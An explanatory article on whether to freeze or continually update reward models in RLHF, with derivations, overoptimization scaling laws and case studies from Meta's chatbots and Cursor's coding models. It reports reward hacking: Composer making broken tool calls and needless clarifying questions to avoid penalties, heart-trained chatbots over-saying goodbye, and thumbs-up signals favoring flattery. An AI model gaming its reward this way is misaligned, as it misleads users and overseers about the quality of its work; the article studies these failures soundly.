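# Freezing versus continually updating reward models in deployed AI systems

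## What does it mean to freeze a reward model?

To freeze a reward model is to stop changing its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that predicts how much people would like that response compared with others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model called the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Instead of freezing the reward model, the developer can retrain it from time to time or let it keep learning from people who use the finished product.

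A game such as Go needs no reward model because its rules determine who won, but most language tasks have no such rules. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem without a defined reward. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the result of every action is perfectly predictable. Because this setup doesn't define what makes a finished answer good, developers have to build the reward from human data. Most of that data consists of comparisons, since people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) counts this difference in difficulty among the main reasons that comparison data works so well.

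### From choices to scores

A labeler sees two responses to the same prompt, y and y′, and chooses one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually rely on a model that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%.

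To build the scorer, developers typically take a language model, attach a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the two scores differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the labeler picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when the labeler picked the lower-scoring one, so a choice that contradicts the current scores changes the parameters more than one that agrees with them.

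Only the differences between a reward model's scores for the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, a property that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states formally. A 7 from a retrained reward model is therefore not comparable with a 7 from its predecessor unless someone has aligned the two scales. A high score also doesn't guarantee a good answer because, as Lambert notes, the chosen response may be the less incorrect of two wrong ones.

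The method also makes an assumption about how people choose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents Bradley–Terry as a random-utility model, in which each response has one hidden reward and each choice reflects that reward plus random noise. Real choices may not fit this model. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern, because scores rank the responses in a single order. The model also has no term for time. Lambert points out that human preferences drift constantly with experience, whereas a reward model fitted to January's comparisons keeps predicting January's choices while its parameters are fixed.

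### From scores to behavior

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard RLHF process into four stages: fine-tuning on example answers, collecting preferences, fitting the reward model, and training the policy with reinforcement learning. In the last stage the developer looks for the policy that does best on this objective:

maximize E[r] − λ KL(policy, reference).

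E[r] is the average score of the policy's own responses. The reference model is an earlier version of the policy, usually the one produced by the first stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(policy(y) / reference(y)) over responses that the policy produces. It equals zero when the two models behave identically and grows when the policy often gives answers that the reference would almost never give. The number λ, which many papers write as β, sets the strength of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

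The objective has an exact solution:

ideal policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y) / λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1. The proof is short. Divide the objective by λ and reverse its sign, and it becomes the KL divergence between the policy and the right-hand side of this equation, minus log Z, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is the right-hand side itself. Actual training only approximates it.

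The ideal policy depends heavily on λ. Suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability, and the reward model scores the first one higher by 1. The ideal policy gives the first answer 52.5% of the time at λ = 10 and 73% of the time at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, the odds in favor of the first answer are about 22,000 to 1. The reference model also matters. If it gave the better answer only 1% of the time, the ideal policy at λ = 1 would still give it less than 3% of the time. If the two answers are equally likely under the reference model but the gap of 1 is a scoring mistake, the ideal policy at λ = 0.1 almost always gives the worse answer. This is the root of overoptimization, in which the score rises while real quality falls.

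Rafailov and colleagues also solved the equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = λ log(policy(y) / reference(y)) plus a constant. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so a developer can train the policy directly on human comparisons, with the policy serving as its own implicit scorer. This method has no separate reward model to freeze, so the developer instead decides whether to keep using the same comparisons or collect new ones.

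### Four things that can stay fixed

Discussions of "frozen" systems often go wrong because the word can apply to at least four things, each of which a developer can fix or change independently.

| What is frozen | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The weights of the model that answers users | The reward model, which can go on learning from new comparisons |
| Reward model | The score that a given response to a given prompt receives | The policy, which can go on training toward that score |
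| Reference model | The starting point from which the KL penalty measures distance | The policy and the reward model |
| Written rules and labeling process | The instructions to labelers and the way they record choices | The labelers themselves, and every model trained on their choices |

Researchers have varied these parts separately. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports results from the same training recipe with a frozen reward model and with one refitted during training. With the frozen one, average answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes earlier work with the opposite arrangement, in which the reward model kept learning while the language model stayed fixed.

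The reference model is the easiest part to overlook. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyzes an online procedure that refits the reward model every round but always penalizes distance from the original reference. Asghari and colleagues instead use a moving anchor, a running average of the policy's recent parameters. A fixed reference penalizes the total distance the policy has moved, while a moving anchor penalizes only its recent movement, so a long series of small steps could in principle take the policy anywhere.

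The written rules are the furthest removed from the reward model's parameters. They include the instructions given to labelers, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, and public statements of intended behavior such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A company can rewrite such a document quickly, but the reward model will keep scoring by the old version until someone collects new labels and retrains it. Labels may also change even if the instructions don't. Lambert lists as open questions whether repetitive labeling shifts labelers' preferences and whether hired workers follow the instructions or their own values. An in-between case is a general-purpose language model that scores by a written rubric, which some developers use. Editing the rubric changes the scores even though every parameter is frozen.

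Users interact with the policy, so a frozen reward model has an effect after release only if the developer resumes training the policy with it or uses its scores to choose between responses. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Lambert stresses that this leaves the underlying model unmodified, and notes that chat companies often use related techniques in their "Pro" tiers. Even so, a larger N gives more chances to select an answer that the reward model overrates.

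### Frozen, periodic and continual

Asghari and colleagues compare three training schedules that correspond closely to the options a developer has after release. All three start from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and learn from choices that arrive in batches of 64.

- **Frozen** (the DeepMind team says "offline"): the starting policy writes all the responses, the reward model gets one fit to the resulting choices, and the policy then trains against that fixed scorer.
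- **Periodic**: after every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, the newest policy takes over the writing of responses. The reward model and the policy then train again from their starting parameters on everything collected so far.
- **Continual** ("online"): both models receive small adjustments after every batch and never go back to the start.

The continual schedule learned far faster. Its best version, which also sought out comparisons where the reward model was uncertain, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the frozen schedule achieved with 200,000. One reason is that it uses on-policy data, meaning responses from the current version of the policy, so the reward model keeps learning about the answers the policy actually gives. No people took part in the experiment. A larger reward model, trained earlier on real human feedback, simulated the choices and graded the results. Because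 that model never changed, the comparison shows how quickly each schedule approaches a fixed target. The experiment did not test how either schedule would cope with users whose wants change, or whose approval is a poor guide to quality.

In a deployed product, the timing of tests matters as much as the timing of updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the prevailing cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Updates happen in separate rounds, and evaluators test the same fixed system that users will later use. Periodic updating of a reward model fits this cycle. Collecting human preference data is slow anyway: Lambert describes a typical contract as running about six weeks, with weekly deliveries and early batches that are often discarded. Continual updating instead uses live user behavior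 to produce a new version every few hours or days. The difference is partly a matter of degree, and a sensible place to draw the line is where there is no longer time for a full evaluation between versions.

The reward model and the policy can also update on different schedules. Even if the reward model updates every hour, users see no change until the policy trains against it or the system uses it to select answers.

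### Memory is not a weight update

A chatbot usually recalls a user's name by looking up a stored note and adding it to the text the model reads before answering. Retrieval from a document library works the same way. Neither process changes the weights of the policy or of any reward model, so neither counts as learning in the sense used here.

A system with frozen weights can still change its behavior a great deal. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) with frozen weights and an external memory, which stored verdicts on past work and later corrections. With Mistral Large as the underlying model, the agents had 2.6 times the single-trial success rate of a baseline that retrieved from a static store, and the memory helped them solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. *Memento-Skills* (2026) also keeps the model's parameters fixed, and all adaptation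 happens in a growing library of skills. A test of the model without its memory may therefore miss part of what users will see.

Memory notes and weight updates differ in where the change is stored and how easily someone can undo it. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that a skill held in memory depends on the stored note, whereas a weight update persists without one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that this matters for safety because a developer can delete a harmful document, but no one knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. The two methods can work together, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds signs that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its stored experience. The same thumbs-down could become a note in memory, a training example for the reward model, or both,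 but only the training example changes what later policies learn to aim for.

### Why the choice is disputed

Critics of freezing argue that a fixed scorer becomes easier to exploit as the policy moves away from the responses the scorer was trained on (*The Flip Side of RLHF*, 2026). However, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found that a frozen scorer's ability to rank correct answers did not decline significantly over 310 training steps in healthy runs. Critics of continual updating argue that a scorer that learns from live users can learn their errors and their preference for flattery. They also argue that safety tests go out of date when a system keeps changing after them, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns.

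## How do deployed systems learn from their users today?

Most of the documented systems learn in rounds, in which a company collects users' reactions, trains on them and releases a new version. Some experiments stopped after one round, Meta's character chatbots got a new version every three to six weeks, and the code editor Cursor can complete a round in about two hours. The reactions may train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy, or engineers may write the reward rule by hand so that only the policy learns from them.

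### An early loop with paid players

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2023) paired crowd workers with an AI agent in a game about collecting matching cards. The workers typed instructions, watched the agent carry them out, and could press a positive or negative button at any time. After each round, the researchers converted the button presses into rewards of +1 or −1 for individual movements, retrained the agent from scratch on all the data so far, and released it to players again. People react late and don't comment on every step, so the conversion rule allowed 0.2 seconds for reaction time and gave a movement without feedback the reward of a later one, up to eight steps ahead. The researchers used this fixed rule throughout instead of a learned reward model.

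Over 11 rounds and 46,573 instructions, the agent's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Some of the gain came from players learning what to ask for and how. To measure this, Suhr and Artzi released the first and last agents side by side without telling players which one they had. The first agent now reached 70.4% and the last 83.6%, so players' learning accounted for roughly a fifth of the improvement. Any before-and-after comparison of a deployed system has this problem. The companies discussed below mostly avoid it with A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users the new version and compare their behavior with that of other users over the same period.

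The game was a favorable setting for learning from feedback. Players scored points only if the agent did its job, so they had little reason to reward a bad performance. Other workers checked a sample of the instructions to judge whether the agent had followed them, which gave the researchers a measure of quality separate from the button presses. In a second experiment, a version trained without negative feedback reached 76.8% in the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for the version that used both positive and negative feedback.

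### Hearts and chat logs at Meta

A heart emoji on a chatbot's message is weak evidence that the answer was good. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, still used it because Meta AI users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying, while the same rise for thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds. This correlation doesn't show that a chatbot trained to collect hearts would keep more users.

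The method, RLUF, starts with a reward model that predicts whether a response will receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the team raised the share of hearted messages to 10% in a training set of a million examples. It then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on the heart score and on helpfulness and safety scores from reward models based on annotators' judgments. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. A training run took a day or two on 256 H100 chips. The team compared helpfulness and safety scores offline, then ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

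Hearts rose from 100 per 100,000 messages to about 110 with the smaller weight (a 9.7% increase) and 128 with the larger one (28%). The average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.46 and 1.28, which Han and colleagues describe as drops of 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because only the differences between a reward model's scores can be interpreted. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the larger drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. Safety violations on a set of test prompts rose from 11.4% to just under 13% in both new versions.

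The trained models also said goodbye too much. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The share of responses with the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the smaller weight and 2.8% with the larger. Both trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, and in one sample a model answered a greeting with a farewell. The heart model was also poor at telling factual responses from false ones. Even so, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier chatbot versions, and Han and colleagues propose using it, alongside other checks, to block bad releases. However, Meta had not optimized any of those ten versions for hearts, so the correlation may not hold for a model trained to raise the score.

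What users write contains more information than an emoji. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analyzed WildChat, a dataset of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Some 26.5% of user messages were renewed attempts that included feedback on the last answer, such as a request for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Their method, RLHI, summarizes each user's past conversations in a short profile and then trains the policy in one of two ways:

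- **Rewrites:** a model revises the unsatisfactory answer in light of the user's follow-up, and the policy learns to prefer the revision to the original.
- **User-based rewards:** the policy writes 64 answers to a prompt, an off-the-shelf reward model scores them with the user's profile as part of its input, and the best and worst answers become a training pair.

In the second variant, the reward model is frozen, but its scores depend on the user's profile. It can rank the same two answers in opposite orders for two users, or change its ranking when a user's profile changes. A developer can therefore keep up with a user's changing preferences, at least in part, without retraining the reward model.

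An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, won 32.5% of these comparisons. Training with a reward model that ignored the profile raised this to 47.9%, and including the profile raised it to 51.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the profile. The profile helped more when the judge compared how well answers suited the particular user, raising the win rate from 52.7% to 61.0%. Rewrites reached 52.0% overall. In a human study, ten participants preferred each trained model to the starting one nearly three-quarters of the time.

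These results call for caution because the judge's test of personal fit cannot separate useful adaptation from telling people what they like to hear. The judge summarized the user's history and chose the answer that matched it better. The feedback was also very noisy. Without a reward model to filter it, the rewrite method gained only 2.5 points instead of about 23. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a live feedback loop, but they did not test one. They trained on fixed logs and released nothing to users.

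### Meta's character chatbots: a new version every few weeks

The most detailed public account of a long-running loop comes from Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*. It covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025, at intervals of 19 to 41 days. A round goes as follows:

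1. Meta samples recent conversations from users and internal testers, filters them for privacy and safety, and limits any one character to 3% of the data.
2. Annotators choose the more engaging of two responses and rewrite poor ones.
3. Engineers train new preference models on these choices. They also train smaller models to predict user signals, such as whether someone will reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.
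4. The policy learns from high-scoring responses to recent prompts and then goes through reinforcement learning, with the preference model as the main source of reward.
5. Candidate versions face standard benchmarks, comparisons with the previous version, checks for problems such as needless refusals, and a safety review that includes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. A seven-day A/B test then measures engagement, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old.

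Nie and colleagues gave user reactions a smaller role than RLUF does because they found that models of user signals were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and click it for the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favored long answers over questions. Users also clicked it at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The team says this reproduced the sycophancy problem that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT, best known from the April 2025 GPT-4o update. The team used two of the signals, continued conversation and thumbs-up, only to help select examples for fine-tuning.

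The results also show how quickly a reward model can lose accuracy. On existing conversations, the preference model from September 2024 picked the annotators' favorite response 72.5% of the time in September's data but only 57.2% in October's. On conversations that annotators held themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about as good as a coin toss. Retraining fixed most of this, and the December model scored 74.2% on the existing conversations from both September and December. But the September model did no worse on December's data than on October's. This looks more like differences between batches, which came from different versions of the chatbot and perhaps different mixes of conversations, than a steady drift in what people want.

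Even an up-to-date reward model doesn't fix every problem. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, so that the reward model could not favor them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The team fixed this by cleaning up the training prompts.

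### Did the updates work?

Nie and colleagues measured engagement breadth, roughly how regularly people used the product, and engagement depth, the amount of activity among people who used it at all. They report that each measure rose in seven of the eight versions released after launch. Breadth fell slightly in version 8 and depth fell in version 12, so six versions improved on both. In four of those six, both gains were statistically clear. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, for version 14, and 19.4% in depth, for version 13.

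Some of the improvement came from a new feature rather than from learning. Version 9 introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, almost exactly that version's total gain. But in a direct comparison, training on prompts from the latest model's conversations, rather than those of earlier versions, raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

Version 12, released in November 2024, was the clear failure. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any version. On prompts from internal testers, the rate was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by only 0.05%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model, producing kinds of responses that the reward model scored unreliably. This overoptimization occurred in a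 live product even though the team was regularly retraining its reward models. A second type of preference model, which the team used partly to guard against such errors, also rated the new version higher 66.8% of the time. Both types were trained on the same preference data, so they could easily share the same mistakes.

The team then decided that a new version's win rate according to the reward model should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large gap between user and internal traffic should count as a warning. Nie and colleagues say that the next three versions kept to these limits, but they report a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11, also a success, had reached 66.5%. The gap between user and internal traffic is a better guide, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version after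 launch. Both rules are tentative because they are based on only one clear failure.

The paper measures preachy tone, needless refusals, instruction violations and positive sentiment, among other things, but not sycophancy, such as agreeing with users when the chatbot should have corrected them. The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from 47% in the first version to 63% in the eighth, which the team counts as an improvement. The increase may reflect a mix of warmth and flattery, which engagement figures cannot distinguish.

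### Cursor: a new model every few hours

Cursor's loops are much faster, taking about five hours each. They update Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Each cycle begins by collecting billions of tokens of user interactions with the current version. Software converts users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all of the model's weights. The new version goes live if a set of tests, including one called CursorBench, shows no significant regressions. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, which the team considers important because user feedback is noisy and training on old data raises the risk of overoptimization.

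In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the code it wrote stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error.

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, has an even shorter cycle. It suggests a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. They do not describe any tests between training and release.

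They illustrate the reward with a simple rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The best policy is therefore to make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real rule is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

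For Tab, an option worth zero is useful because it lets the model stay silent. In Composer, similar options led to two exploits:

- **Broken tool calls.** Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Engineers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model could avoid a negative reward on a hard task by making a broken call. Training reinforced this behavior until the engineers began counting broken calls as negative examples.
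- **Needless clarifying questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. By asking a question it could put off a risky edit, and with it the risk of a penalty. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward ever pushed the model back toward editing, and left alone its editing rate would have fallen steeply. The engineers caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate.

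Meta's signals discouraged clarifying questions, whereas Composer asked too many. The thumbs-up model scored these questions too low, and the chatbots trained on hearts asked fewer of them. How often a system asks them seems to depend heavily on scoring details that users don't see.

In both of Cursor's loops, the policy learns continually, but the reward stays the same until an engineer notices a problem and rewrites it. Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are more likely to be caught in live use than in simulation, because real users have work to finish and each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. That is plausible for code that doesn't run, but less so for behavior that users enjoy or for damage that appears later. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit causes a fault a month later, the model has probably already learned to treat that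 edit as a success.

### Do Dots and Muse learn or just remember?

It is less clear whether any general-purpose assistant works like this. OpenAI launched Dots, a line of always-on personal agents, on September 29, 2026. The Japanese version of its announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes them as learning continually from feedback and gradually picking up a user's preferences, way of thinking and standards for good work. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) adds that Dots run on the existing GPT-6 Astra model and that each has its own cloud computer. OpenAI may be updating weights, but one shared model with separate stored notes for each user would fit its description equally well.

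The evidence for memory is more direct for Muse, Meta's personal agent. According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), internal instructions show that the agent keeps continuously updated files on its users and their contacts. Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), citing a WIRED report, reports that the agent updates them hourly. These updates change the agent's stored notes rather than its weights.

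Public evidence therefore doesn't show that either agent updates its weights from live use, but it also doesn't rule out slower training on logged conversations, which Meta did with its character chatbots. What an agent learns from one user may also reach others, since TIME reports that Muse shares anonymized insights across its system. If other people's agents read those insights as text, a lesson from one user could affect many others without any change in weights.

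## Why does a fixed reward model become less reliable?

A frozen reward model always gives the same score to the same answer, so it becomes less reliable only when something around it changes. One cause is distribution shift, in which training moves the policy toward kinds of answers that were rare or missing in the reward model's training data. Correcting this requires people to judge the new answers. The other cause is preference drift, in which people's preferences or the facts behind a good answer change, so the old labels no longer match what people would choose today. In that case, people need to judge the old answers again.

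### The rise and fall of the gold score

The classic experiment on distribution shift comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true quality repeatedly during training would have required a huge number of human judgments, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on pairs of answers labeled by the gold model, then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

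In best-of-n sampling, with the proxy choosing among n answers, the gold score closely followed the curve

R = d(a − bd).

Here R is the improvement over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones. That divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant a describes how quickly real quality improves at the start of optimization, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b).

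If a = 1 and b = 0.1, R peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. Best-of-n would never reach even the peak in practice, because d = 5 means a KL divergence of 25, which takes about 200 billion answers per prompt. With 1,000 answers, d is about 2.4 and R is about 1.8. With a worse proxy, where b = 0.2, R would peak at only 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions were correct up to n = 60,000.

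For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R = d(a − b log d), with different constants. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping and did not raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

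Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

### What retraining can and cannot fix

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from plain noise. If a score is true quality plus random error, picking the highest scores also picks lucky errors. When both parts follow a normal distribution, the real share of any gain in score is

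Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

so with equal variances, half of the gain is real. This kind of noise makes progress slower than the scores suggest, but it can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall on unfamiliar answers. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the training data. The proxy will then reward length, and optimization will push answers past the point where extra length helps.

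Retraining on the current policy's answers makes them less unfamiliar. Gao and colleagues calculated how much this could help if a developer covered the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up, the gold score becomes

R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

The benefit is b·d·log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds, k, adds the same amount. In this formula, retraining does not reduce the losses captured by a, which include those from noise. Taken literally, the formula also implies that ten rounds could reach ten times the peak of a single round, and such growth can't continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the rounds became too short, and they did not test it.

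The gold model was also right by definition and never changed, so the experiment leaves out cases in which the labels themselves fail to reflect what people want.

### How far a fixed set of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

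√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. As long as K is below log M, moving further from the reference model can still pay. Beyond that point the comparisons can't support any further gain, and more optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

In the theoretical model, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can at most identify the best of those 2M. The logarithm arises because, if quality follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best of m random answers grows only like √(2 log m). Finding a slightly better answer therefore requires many more answers.

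Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. √log M accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

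According to this theory, a frozen reward model supports a limited amount of training, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind raises that limit only slowly. A short run may never reach the limit, which would fit the finding in *Unlocking the Critic* that a frozen scorer held up over 310 training steps. But the theory assumes that the developer chooses all the answer pairs to compare without knowing how good the answers are. It doesn't cover a developer who keeps collecting comparisons from an improving policy, which is when updating should have its biggest advantage.

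### Keeping the scorer in step without new labels

Old labels can do more work if the reward model concentrates on the relevant ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model usually can't match human judgment everywhere, so training makes it most accurate on the answers that are common in its data. Even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy may therefore not produce the best scorer for a later policy. Their method, OCRM, retrains the reward model at intervals on the same comparisons but gives each one the weight

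now(chosen) × now(rejected) / (start(chosen) × start(rejected)),

where "now" and "start" are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give to an answer. If the current policy is twice as likely to write one answer and three times as likely to write the other, the comparison counts six times as much.

Such weights can vary greatly, so the team raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.014 and makes the correction very gentle. OCRM also moves the reference model for the KL penalty to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-run test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from updating the reference model rather than from correcting the reward model. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary training did not match the full method.

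*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing an answer. A small attention module extracts information from these states and combines it with what the reward model computes from the text. After each policy update, the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt become a new training pair. Only the attention module and the final scoring layer are trained on these pairs. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, which limits the computation needed.

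The hidden states seem to matter. With Llama 3 8B, replacing them with random noise cut the policy's win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% it reached with an ordinary frozen reward model. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. Because the test set was fixed, this shows that the reward model improved overall, but not that it stayed accurate on the policy's newest answers.

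*The Flip Side of RLHF* describes a third method, SAVE, which gives the reward model an extra output that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. Answers that score above this average become positive examples, and those below it become negative ones. SAVE drops answers close to the average, but less strictly as training goes on. It raised average accuracy across six reward-model benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, while continued training on old comparisons reached 76.4%. When the policy was frozen and stopped producing new kinds of answers, SAVE reached only 76.5%.

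The results of such self-training depend heavily on how it is done. Replacing the learned prediction with the plain average of each group's scores reduced accuracy to 68.6%. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, as R2M does but without the hidden states, left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.1%.

The table shows win rates for policies trained with frozen and updated reward models. The opponents and judges differ from test to test, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

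| Method and test | Frozen scorer | Updated scorer |
|---|---|---|
| OCRM, summaries (Pythia 1B) | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| OCRM, summaries (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| R2M, summaries (Pythia 2.8B) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| R2M, chat (Llama 3 8B) | 28.4% | 34.5% |
| SAVE, chat (Qwen3 4B) | 51.7% | 53.3% |

Updating helped in every row, but all the policies were small and other models judged the results. The gains may also depend on the setup. In the SAVE paper's test of R2M on Qwen3 4B, the win rate rose only from 51.7% to 52.0%. None of the three methods collects human feedback on the policy's new answers. R2M and SAVE train the reward model on its own judgments, which could reinforce its mistakes.

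### Fresh judgments of new answers

Online preference learning collects new choices as the policy changes. In the Google DeepMind experiment, updating produced only part of the tenfold reduction in the number of choices needed. The best version generated 16 answers to each prompt and asked for a choice between the two on which 100 small scoring networks disagreed most. For a question about the sentiment of a text, it compared "positive" with "neutral" instead of "Positive" with "Positive sentiment", because a choice between two answers that mean the same thing would give the reward model almost no information.

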